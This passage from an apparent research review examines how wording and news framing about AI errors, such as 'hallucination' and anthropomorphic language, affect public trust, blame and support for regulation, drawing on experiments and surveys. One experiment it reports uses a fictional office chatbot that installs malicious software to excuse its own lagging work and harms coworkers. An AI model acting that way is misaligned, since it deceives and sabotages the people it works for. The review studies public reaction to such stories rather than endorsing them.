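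The content of the guidelines, rather than the label "trustworthy", may explain the result about well-being. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that the "trustworthy" guidelines said such AI "should care about ethical norms", which may have led participants directly to their answer. Even if the label was responsible, participants who thought the technology more caring did not, as a group, think it more competent or say that they were more likely to use it.

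### Blame for an AI's bad advice

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) used a text much closer to a news story about a chatbot failure. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and analyzed responses from the 122 who finished and could recall the main facts. The students read about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed the advice were hospitalized, and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

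The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100. The average ratings were almost the same in both groups.

| Party | Agent wording | Instrument wording |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The differences for the AI and the company are very small, about 0.02 and 0.12 standard deviations. Petersen and Almor argue that averages summarize these ratings poorly because many students gave ratings of exactly 0, 50 or 100. They used a statistical model suited to such data and allowed the effect of wording to vary with students' experience of AI. In this analysis, students with little experience held the AI more responsible after reading the agent version, while more experienced students did not. The interaction between wording and experience had a p-value of .032.

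They also concluded that the agent version led all participants to hold the company less responsible, which would support the fear that anthropomorphic language protects AI companies. The evidence for this conclusion is poor. On average, readers of the agent version held the company slightly more responsible. In a model where the effect of wording depends on experience, the main coefficient for wording applies only to people at one level of experience, so it can't support a claim about all participants.

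The finding about inexperienced students is more plausible but needs to be repeated in a larger sample. Half of the students rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100, so there were few experienced students to compare them with. The two versions also differed in more than grammar. Only the agent version called the advice an error, and only the instrument version said that Dr. A.I. relied on "the company's data", which reminds readers of the company's role.

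*Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (Petersen, 2025), a later dissertation, reports that agent wording can increase the responsibility people give an AI for good outcomes as well as bad ones. It also used eye-tracking, which can pick up reactions that people don't report. After reading agent wording, people found it easier to process sentences in which an AI was the subject of a verb that normally needs a living subject. This suggests that the wording affects how people read the next sentence, but it doesn't show that they trust the AI more or want different laws.

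Wording could plausibly change judgments of responsibility without changing trust. Petersen and Almor describe an earlier experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky about a restaurant fire. Some people read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". Those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more, and another team later replicated the result. The grammar of a sentence suggests who caused an event, which bears directly on who is responsible. Trust depends more on how well a system is likely to perform next time, and both versions of the Dr. A.I. story report the same failure.

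People also distinguish between kinds of mental capacity. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker who acts. They separate this kind of agency from the capacity to feel. A reader could accept that Dr. A.I. did something harmful without thinking that it has feelings or generally gives good advice.

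Even a small effect on blame could matter in court. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. The tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a jury that had read many stories in which chatbots "decide" and "invent" might be more receptive.

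The other experiments, however, don't support a general effect on blame. Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence that anthropomorphic language made no difference to the responsibility people assigned to users, developers or the AI itself, and Dorsch and Deroy found no difference in blame. This may be because participants in both studies first read the anthropomorphic or plain text, then judged incidents described in the same words for everyone. In the Dr. A.I. story, the wording that varied described the harmful event itself. If grammar affects blame only for the event being described, background articles about AI would have little influence, but the wording of a report about a particular failure could still matter.

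### Testing "hallucination" directly

Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026) came closest to testing the word directly, in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*. They showed 546 people the same chatbot conversation, labeled either as containing fabricated information or as verified and accurate. People who saw the "fabricated" label reported less trust and more frustration. But the labels gave them different information about whether the answers were true, so this is an effect of content rather than wording.

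The existing experiments on wording can't replace a direct test either. The anthropomorphic text on language models that Hou and colleagues used explains how the technology works and praises some of its results. It doesn't contain the word "hallucination" or report a chatbot failure. A word for a failure might affect readers differently from a word such as "think", which makes a system sound capable.

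These experiments also provide little evidence about whether wording changes the mental capacities people attribute to AI. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people who watched a video presenting language models as companions attributed more cognitive and emotional capacities to the models than other participants did. Videos that presented the models as machines or tools changed attitudes toward them but not beliefs about their mental capacities. The videos differed in message as well as wording, but the results show that brief exposure can affect mind attribution, which Hou and colleagues did not measure.

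A harder problem is that participants in that study took only 38 minutes on average, including both surveys, while newspaper readers may see the same word hundreds of times over several years. Repetition could produce a larger effect. It could also mean that the effect had already happened, since 89 percent of participants had used a chatbot and most had probably read about AI in human terms long before the study. In that case, one more anthropomorphic text would change little, and one plain text would be too weak to reverse what they had learned. On the other hand, participants were paid to read closely and were tested on the content, which should make an immediate effect easier to find than among people skimming the news.

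The samples are another limitation. Sixty-one percent of participants were under 40, and Prolific's users are not typical of the US public in age or education. If Petersen and Almor are right that inexperienced readers are more sensitive to wording, studies of people who often use computers will tend to underestimate the effect on everyone else.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Every participant would read that a lawyer had asked a chatbot for precedents and that one of the court cases in its answer did not exist. The report would then refer to the problem several times, using a different term for each group:

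- "hallucination"
- "confabulation"
- "fabrication"
- "error"
- "false output"

Every version says that the case doesn't exist, so readers would learn the same facts about what happened whichever term they saw. A sixth group would read the "error" version with an added fact, such as that testers had found invented cases in 12 of 100 answers. If only this group's beliefs changed, the researchers would know that their questions could detect a change in belief.

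Readers would estimate how many of the chatbot's next 100 citations would be real, and bet a small amount on one of them. They would divide 100 points of blame among the lawyer, the company and the chatbot. They would rate the chatbot's intelligence and capacity for feeling, and say whether they supported a specific rule, such as fines for companies whose chatbots invent legal cases.

The study would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two terms, if each person is measured once, after reading. With 170 people per group, roughly the size of the main groups in the study by Hou and colleagues, researchers could expect to detect only differences about three times as large. They should also decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, since the strength of the evidence for "no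 effect" depends on that choice.

According to the article from United Nations University, the "hallucination" metaphor feeds both "breathless hype and dystopian fear". If the word made some readers more impressed by AI and others more afraid of it, their answers could cancel out and leave the average unchanged, so the researchers would need to compare how widely opinions varied in each group as well as the averages. They could also send some participants several more reports over the following month, always with the same term, and then question everyone again. That would test whether repetition strengthens an effect too small to see after one article.

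## Experiments that change the story told about AI

Changing only the words used for AI made little difference in most experiments. Giving readers different facts, or stressing different consequences, has had more effect, as did the text about AI's dangers that Hou and colleagues used. But most experiments of this kind contrast AI's benefits with its risks, and few describe a failure. No published experiment appears to have shown people a news report of a chatbot's factual error and then asked them what other chatbots can do, or how governments should regulate them. The closest evidence concerns government algorithms that made mistakes and an imaginary office chatbot that sabotaged its colleagues.

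### Two earlier experiments

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of presenting AI in a nationally representative US survey before ChatGPT was released. Some respondents read about AI as a source of "social progress" and others as a "Pandora's box". Those who read the progress version were more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films had no effect on respondents' opinions.

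In an experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and Maes told people, before they used a mental-health chatbot, that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The descriptions made different claims about the chatbot, so the experiment varied more than wording. The result suggests that what people hear about a chatbot can affect their experience of it, at least when they hear it just before using that chatbot.

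### Risk and progress in two German experiments

In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) compared reading about AI with talking to it. They ran two online experiments in Germany in August 2025, after preregistering the hypotheses and methods of both.

In one experiment, 862 people read a short news article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article had a progress version, which stressed the benefits to society and AI's role in supporting people, and a risk version, which stressed uncertainty, possible harm and accountability. It also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. Participants then rated the AI on seven-point scales for trust, credibility and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it.

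In Silva Luna and colleagues' study, progress framing raised trust by 0.43 points among people who read no description of the AI, and the machine-like description, "precise and objective", raised it by 0.48 among people who read the risk version. The figures are limited to these groups because the statistical model allows the effect of the framing to depend on the description. Adding up the published coefficients gives each group's trust in the AI relative to people who read the risk version with no description.

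| Description of the chatbot | Risk version | Progress version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Five of the six groups had fairly similar levels of trust in the AI, and the sixth trusted it less. With two of the three descriptions of the chatbot, trust was almost the same whether the story was about progress or risk. Progress framing raised trust by only about 0.14 points on average across all three descriptions. According to the paper's summary, machine-like wording "further improved trust", but it did not raise trust among people who read the progress version.

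The other ratings followed a similar pattern. Among people who read no description, progress framing also raised perceived usefulness by 0.35 points and intention to use the AI by 0.34, but neither increase remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Its effect on credibility was not significant. Among people who read that the chatbot was precise and objective, those who saw the progress version rated it about a quarter of a point less useful than those who saw the risk version.

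Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that a story about risk leaves readers looking for reassurance, which either description can supply, while readers of a hopeful story don't need it. That is plausible, but they had expected the descriptions to work best alongside the progress framing. Calling a medical chatbot precise also makes a claim about how well it works, so some of the increase in trust may be due to the content of the descriptions rather than their style.

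People's existing relationship with AI mattered more to their trust than the article did. The researchers combined participants' attitudes toward, knowledge of and use of AI into an index of "AI competence", and each additional point on this index was associated with 0.76 points more trust. This association is partly circular, since people who like AI can be expected to trust it. More usefully, the study found that the framing affected people with high and low scores about equally, whereas in the experiment on the fictional "Dr. A.I.", wording seemed to affect only students with little experience of AI.

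In the other experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labor shortages, again in either a progress or a risk version. They then talked to a chatbot about a different subject, brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human portrait and a warm manner, and others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and gave concise, factual answers.

In this experiment, the article's framing had no significant direct effect on any rating of the chatbot. The estimated effect on trust among InfoBot's users was 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.32. The researchers did find an indirect effect, in which the progress version made people less afraid and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more. This effect was about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. It is less certain than the other results because the researchers assigned the articles at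 random but measured fear without manipulating it, so something else may have made the same people both less afraid and more trusting.

Kai's human-like design strengthened people's sense of personal connection with the chatbot by 0.54 points. It did not make them trust the chatbot more overall, find it more credible or useful, or intend to use it more. This fits the advice experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, in which people who saw more capacity for feeling in ChatGPT did not take more of its advice.

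The two experiments do not establish that news framing stops mattering once people try a chatbot for themselves, because they also used different articles on different topics, and the chatbot's subject was unrelated to the article that came before it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a clear effect when they described the chatbot that people were about to use.

Silva Luna and colleagues originally planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every item in more than one block of questions, a common sign of inattention. That rule would have removed 73.5 percent of participants in the reading experiment and 75.7 percent in the chatbot experiment. After recruiting people for the reading experiment but before analyzing any data, they raised the threshold to five or more blocks. The new rule removed 47 of the 909 people who completed the reading experiment. In the chatbot experiment,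 they removed 180 of 1,048 participants, including people who never sent the chatbot a message.

The timing makes it unlikely that they chose the new rule to get a better result. The old rule was probably too strict, because several blocks had only three or four similar questions, which an attentive person might well answer identically. But the data may now include many people who clicked through without much thought. Careless answers usually make real differences harder to detect, so the lack of a framing effect in the chatbot experiment is weaker evidence than a sample of 868 would suggest.

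Both articles were also about how AI might help or harm society, and the medical one reported a success. Neither was about a chatbot making a mistake.

### Whether a story can change policy views

Unlike the German experiments, the preregistered experiment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) included questions about regulation. It involved 2,142 people in the United States and focused on energy use. The results are therefore not direct evidence about chatbot failures, but they do show how far a short text can move opinions about policy.

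A positive text said that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent when combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. A negative text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text cited either a scientific source or a news article, and a control group read nothing. Participants answered most questions on scales from −100 to 100.

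| Outcome | After positive text | After negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The figures show differences from the control group. Readers of the two kinds of text ended up about 50 points apart on AI's environmental impact but only about 10 points apart on regulation. The control group already favored stricter rules, with an average of about 42, and so did people who read the positive text.

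The paper's summary says that positive messages lowered support for regulation, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The 4.2-point drop had a p-value of .069, above the usual cut-off of .05. The 5.4-point rise after negative messages had a p-value of .027. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. The more common two-sided test would double the p-values, and neither result would be significant.

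The difference between the two groups of readers is clearer. If the five experimental groups were about equal in size, the 10-point gap on regulation is roughly four times its standard error, the typical amount such a gap would vary by chance. A story's content can therefore change policy views, though it is hard to say how much of the change came from the good news and how much from the bad.

The effect on support for a policy also depended on how closely the story matched that policy. Support for subsidies for saving energy in buildings rose by 15 points after a text on the same topic. A story about a lawyer who used citations invented by a chatbot might similarly increase support for rules on AI in courts but do little for a general AI law. Whether the experiment's text cited a scientist or the news made almost no difference.

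### Whether one failure lowers belief in all AI

Readers who learn that one company's chatbot invented a court case may think less of that chatbot, of all chatbots or of AI in general. Researchers call the last two effects spillover. If spillover is strong, a few famous failures could shape beliefs about products that were not involved.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *Algorithmic Transference*, with 13 preregistered studies and 3,724 participants. Several studies used real news articles about government algorithms. One article described how an algorithm in Arkansas cut home care for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of the participants read this version, and half read that a person had made the decision. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate benefits in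 Kentucky.

People who had read about the algorithm rated the other algorithm an average of 5.32 on a scale from 1 to 7, while people who had read about the human official rated the other official 4.84. The gap was similar in a nationally representative sample (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 against 4.78). These ratings come close to measuring perceived capability.

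Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as much alike but humans as individuals. To test this, they told some participants that states hired different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. The rating for the other algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as the rating for a person. It also fell to the human level when participants learned that a person would make the final decision. Participants' scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference.

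These studies don't establish whether reading about a failure lowers people's opinion of algorithms, which matters for the question about chatbots. Every participant read about a failure, so those who expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second official may already have thought poorly of algorithms. The finding about contractors counts against that explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after participants learned that the algorithms differed.

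Some of the human versions were also hard to believe. In one, a single poorly trained person had pushed people across the United Kingdom into poverty by getting their payments wrong. Readers could reasonably treat that employee as an exception and expect the next one to do better. This is less of a problem with the Arkansas story, which had about the same result.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, included the comparison that Longoni and colleagues lacked and used a story much more like the misbehavior stories in the press. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In the immoral version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its coworkers' work suffered, and many of them got into trouble. In the neutral version, it installed ordinary software by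 the usual procedure.

People who read the immoral version thought worse of chatbot assistants in general. Asked how likely such assistants were to do things like break the law against orders, they gave an average of 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.74 among people who read the neutral version. They also thought chatbots deserved less moral concern. But the ratings for human assistants also rose, from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

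In a second experiment, with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked participants about all AIs or all humans. One bad AI still damaged the reputation of AIs in general, but one bad human did not do the same for humanity. The difference may have less to do with AI than with familiarity, since people have met enough humans to know that one saboteur is weak evidence about the rest.

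Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgments and did not ask how capable chatbots were. Someone who expects chatbots to break the law even when told not to may think they are defective, or powerful enough to do as they like. The experiment shows that a misbehavior story can spread distrust from one system to others, but it does not show whether such stories raise or lower perceived capability.

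*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four more experiments, in different settings, in which people generalized more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. It gives another explanation, that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If people generalize because they think all AI systems are alike, news that another company's product works differently should limit the damage. If they think AI can't learn, news that the company has fixed the fault should help more.

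The effects of direct experience seem to spread in the same way. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had used several algorithms and seen one perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. Even a single odd answer may lower confidence in one product. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a summary of Dreyfuss and Raux's work, which mentions a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users drew strong conclusions from answers that were less like a human's, even though those answers were no less informative than others.

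Before collecting data, Anthis and colleagues predicted that an error on an easy task would do at least as much damage as two additional errors, reasoning that it would be more surprising and leave people less sure what else the tool will get wrong. The bids in their experiment gave little support to the idea that easy errors are worse, so it is unclear whether the silliest failures spread furthest.

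Good news can also spill over, even from one subject to another. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the text about saving energy in buildings made people about 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although it didn't mention chatbots. The text about electricity use lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points and their plans to use chatbots by about 9. The drop in planned use is less surprising because that text named ChatGPT.

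Generalizing from one failure is sometimes justified. The proof by Kalai and colleagues applies to language models in general, so a reader who hears that ChatGPT invented a court case has good reason to check citations from Gemini or Claude too. That reader has much less reason to doubt a program that detects card fraud, which works differently and fails in other ways. The existing experiments can't show whether people make this distinction, because none compared how a chatbot's failure affects beliefs about other chatbots with how it affects beliefs about unrelated kinds of AI.

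The experiments also do not show whether spillover leads to demands for regulation. Longoni and colleagues came closest with a study of trust in a police department that monitored child abuse. After reading about a failure in another department, people rated their trust in this one at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. Expecting further mistakes accounted for only about a quarter of the gap. Much of the rest may reflect unease about giving such work to an algorithm at all, which people could have felt without reading about a failure.

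### How long the effects last

Nobody knows how long these effects last, because the researchers questioned people in the same session in which they read the text. Silva Luna and colleagues measured responses immediately after the reading or the chat, and sessions averaged about 9 minutes in the reading experiment and 14 in the chatbot experiment. Brodeur and colleagues left it to future research to determine how long their effects last and what role repeated exposure plays. The studies by Longoni and colleagues and Manoli and colleagues also measured first reactions.

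Some effects may fade faster than others. Someone who learns that AI could use as much electricity as Ireland may remember it for months. The German risk article lowered trust in one group, which could have been a passing mood, although the researchers found no sign that fear or hope explained it. Outside an experiment, a person may read about an invented court case one day and a new mathematical proof the next. None of these experiments showed participants both kinds of story.

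## Surveys on chatbot mistakes, trust and regulation

Outside experiments, people see both good and bad news about AI over several years, and many also use chatbots themselves. Surveys can record what people believe after this exposure, but they rarely show which influence produced the belief. Most Americans think chatbots make mistakes, but few cite those mistakes as their main reason for worrying about AI.

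### How many people expect mistakes

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. The researchers asked about "generative AI", which they explained as AI that creates new content, giving an advanced chatbot as an example.

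Seventy percent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes sometimes, often or very often. Another 18 percent said that it rarely does, and 2 percent said never. For each of five kinds of mistake, a majority said that it happens at least sometimes. One of the five was making up things that don't exist, so most people seem to know about hallucination, even if they don't know the word. Only 11 percent thought that AI never gets facts wrong, while 30 percent thought that it never makes typos or grammatical errors. Respondents were right to expect factual errors more than spelling errors, since language models learn spelling far more easily than facts such as birthdays.

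Before mentioning mistakes, the researchers asked people how trustworthy AI's results are. More called them trustworthy than untrustworthy, but only 11 percent called them very trustworthy.

Three of the five authors work at Google, and the other two work at the Ad Council Research Institute, part of a nonprofit that produces public service advertising. The main results are hardly favorable to Google's products, so its involvement is not a strong reason to doubt them. It matters more for the paper's advice to companies, which a chatbot seller would probably welcome. Respondents marked the words they liked and disliked in sample notices, and they preferred "Double-check for accuracy!" to statements that AI can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues therefore recommend that companies avoid vague, repeated warnings, though they add that new users may need reminders. But the exercise measured only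 what people liked, and a warning that annoys people might still make them check an answer.

### Why people who expect mistakes may still trust AI

Kelley and colleagues calculated odds ratios to see which attitudes went with each belief. The odds of an answer are the number of people who give it divided by the number who don't. Suppose that 20 percent of unconcerned people think AI often makes mistakes, so their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 4.55 for very concerned people would put their odds at about 1.14, which means that 53 percent of them think so. That share would be less than three times as large as the share of unconcerned people, although the odds are more than four times as large.

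| Attitude, compared with people who have none of it | Odds ratio for high trust in results | Odds ratio for expecting mistakes often or very often |
|---|---|---|
| Finds generative AI very or extremely useful | 21.17 | 0.26 |
| Very or extremely excited about it | 9.38 | 0.80 (not significant) |
| Very or extremely concerned about it | 0.26 | 4.55 |
| Very familiar with it | 2.34 | 2.64 |

The figure of 21 for usefulness is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8 to 54. It is also partly circular, because few people would call a tool extremely useful if they couldn't trust its results. The last row is more informative. People who were very familiar with generative AI had higher odds both of trusting its results and of expecting frequent mistakes. They may have learned which answers need checking. If so, learning about errors could make people more selective without making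 them trust chatbots less overall.

The researchers also asked whether, why and how people check AI's results. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, about 59 percent of the sample, about 75 percent said they check at least sometimes. The people who reported checking therefore make up about 45 percent of everyone surveyed. A quarter of the 890 said they compare the results with other sources, often by using a search engine. Another 11 percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which won't catch made-up results that seem plausible.

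The true rate of checking is probably lower, because people like to appear careful and this question came after two about AI's mistakes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites an international study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66 percent of employees said they had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. That result is compatible with the US survey's if many people check some answers and not others. One respondent to the US survey admitted to never checking "out of laziness", and another trusted AI because "it has access to the entire internet".

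### Mistakes as a reason to worry about AI or avoid it

Mistakes come up less often when researchers ask why AI is risky. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found that 57 percent rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Pew asked some of them to give their main reason in their own words. According to Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 27 percent mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections, 18 percent the accuracy of information, 17 percent human control of AI, and 11 percent its use for bad purposes.

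In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2025), answers in the accuracy category were mostly about deception by people. Eleven percent said that it is hard to tell what is real, 6 percent mentioned the spread of misinformation, and only 3 percent mentioned "AI mistakes, including hallucinations". Kelley and colleagues cite the last figure as 3 percent of respondents, but it is 3 percent of the 1,515 people in a random half of the sample who had rated the risks as high or very high. That is a little under 2 percent of all adults.

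Two percent is a very small share after more than two years of stories about invented court cases and glue on pizza. More Americans than that may worry about errors, because Pew asked for a main reason, and someone who feared losing a job might not have mentioned chatbots' mistakes as well. The question also concerned risks to society, while many people probably think of a wrong answer as a risk to whoever relies on it.

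By contrast, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, lists inaccurate information among the main reasons people gave for calling AI unsafe. The word "unsafe" may suggest a faulty product, whereas "risks for society" suggests something larger. In a survey by Li and colleagues that Kelley and colleagues cite, 27 percent of US adults mentioned failures such as hallucinations when they considered fictional scenarios involving AI. People seem to think of errors readily when a question prompts them to.

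Accuracy also matters to people who avoid chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 51 percent said they did not use chatbots. Among these non-users, 45 percent said a major reason they didn't use chatbots was that they didn't trust them to give accurate information, and another 30 percent called this a minor reason. Those who called it a major reason make up about 23 percent of all adults, far more than the share who named AI's mistakes in the question about risk. But more non-users gave lack of interest (60 percent) or concern about their personal information (54 percent) as a major reason.

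Distrust of AI also goes well beyond doubts about its accuracy. In a poll of 1,099 US adult citizens that began on 31 March, YouGov (2026) found that 47 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 45 percent trusted it not much or not at all. Only 23 percent trusted it to make ethical decisions. In a February poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that only 35 percent trusted AI in general a great deal or a fair amount. More people thus trusted AI to get facts right than trusted it overall, whereas we would expect the opposite if factual errors were the main source of distrust.

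Many people use AI without trusting it very much. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) reports that about 20 percent of Americans had recently used AI for financial advice, but fewer than one in three had at least some confidence in such advice, compared with 79 percent for human advisers. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72 percent of adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on matters such as loans or parole without human supervision. If a poll's only question is whether people "trust AI", its results can't distinguish someone who avoids AI from someone who uses it every day and checks its output.

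### What predicts support for regulation

The fear that error stories distort policy depends on a link between trust and support for regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) studied this link in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a nationally representative US survey of 1,099 people conducted in mid-2023. Respondents rated six statements from 1 to 7. Three statements, about public campaigns and government regulation, measured support for slowing AI development. The other three measured support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

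The researchers then estimated how strongly trust and perceived risk predicted these views, holding age, education, politics and other characteristics constant. They reported the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary.

| Change of one standard deviation in | Change in support for slowing AI | Change in support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
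| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor by a wide margin. Respondents who rated the risk 1.6 points higher than otherwise similar people supported slowing AI by about three quarters of a point more. Adding perceived risk to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 28 to 46 percent for support for slowing AI, and from 20 to 46 percent for support for bans.

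Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans worry that AI "could make critical errors and harm individuals" and that this concern predicts support for regulation. However, they did not ask about errors; their measure of risk combined agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. Someone who had read about Sydney or a warning from Geoffrey Hinton could agree with all four without thinking that chatbots get facts wrong. Another person might know that chatbots invent court cases but think AI endangers only the lawyers who cite them without checking.

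The researchers acknowledge that their survey can't show what caused what either. Fear of AI may lead people to support regulation, but people who want to slow AI for other reasons, such as dislike of large technology companies, may also be more willing to agree that it is harmful. Such findings also depend on what researchers hold constant, as the results for trust in government show. Overall, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI, because they also tended to trust AI and the companies that make it. But among people with similar trust in AI and these companies, those who trusted governments more were more supportive of regulation.

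Bullock and colleagues also recorded how often people used AI or came across news and stories about it. Those with more exposure supported slowing AI slightly less, but this difference disappeared after accounting for trust. The researchers averaged the answers about use and news into one score, so the results don't show whether reading about AI had any effect of its own.

Even if the links were causal, a typical article would probably change policy views very little through trust. In the German experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues, the largest effect of a progress framing on trust was 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Based on figures from Bullock and colleagues, a change of that size would shift support for slowing AI by about 0.07 points, or by about 0.15 if perceived risk could change along with trust. This estimate is rough because the two teams measured trust differently and in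 different countries. A story that changed how dangerous AI seems could change policy views more, so stories about chatbot misbehavior are more likely to influence them than reports of wrong answers.

Later surveys show widespread unease about AI but don't link it to errors. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Neither question measures whom people blame when a chatbot gives a false answer. A person could hold the user responsible in such a case, as Judge Castel largely did in *Mata v. Avianca*, and still distrust the company.

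Politics also affects confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, which explains the parties' opposite shifts much better than chatbot behavior does.

### Personal experience as a rival explanation

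People can learn that chatbots make mistakes by using them. Among the respondents Kelley and colleagues quote, one had received "references that didn't exist", and another reported finding many mistakes in answers to very simple prompts. People with such experiences don't need news coverage to learn about hallucination, so if a survey finds that they are skeptical, researchers can't attribute that skepticism to the press.

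Between December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations had affected their trust in chatbots. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 68 percent had knowingly encountered a hallucination. Forty-nine percent said their trust was unchanged, 20 percent reported a minor loss and 31 percent a significant loss. These figures appear to include users who had never noticed a hallucination, so the share with unchanged trust among those who had noticed one could be higher or lower.

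Participants' explanations suggest that many adjusted their trust to the task. One fully trusted ChatGPT when a wrong answer would do no harm, but trusted it 70 to 80 percent when the information had to be correct. Others had little trust to lose because they had been skeptical from the start. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages are a poor guide to the general public. The study is more useful for showing how differently people can respond to the same kind of failure.

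Some participants lost trust after first learning about hallucinations from an example in the questionnaire, which looks more like the effect of a news story. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now felt unreliable, and another considered giving up ChatGPT. A single example of an error can evidently alarm chatbot users who have never heard of the problem. There must be fewer such users now, and 82 percent of the users in this study already knew about hallucinations.

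Experience can also increase trust. One respondent to the US survey checked AI's answers at first but became "more trusting" with longer use. In Pew's 2026 survey, 58 percent of chatbot users said the tools made them better informed, and 10 percent said the tools made them less informed. Experience corrects a belief only when people discover the error, so some users who felt better informed may have accepted false answers without noticing.

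Direct use doesn't seem to fully explain why people expect generative AI to make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues found that users and non-users expected mistakes at similar rates, and that use had no significant effect after controlling for attitudes and familiarity. Non-users could have got this belief from the news, friends or social media, or simply guessed that a new technology would be unreliable. Some may also have seen errors in the AI summaries above search results without counting this as using AI.

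News and experience are also hard to separate over time because both increased. According to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in late 2022 to 48 percent in February 2026. In July 2023, 18 percent had used ChatGPT, and 44 percent used it by February 2026. The two also affect each other. A reader who learns about invented citations may start to notice them, while one who decides that chatbots are unreliable may never try one and find out where they work well.

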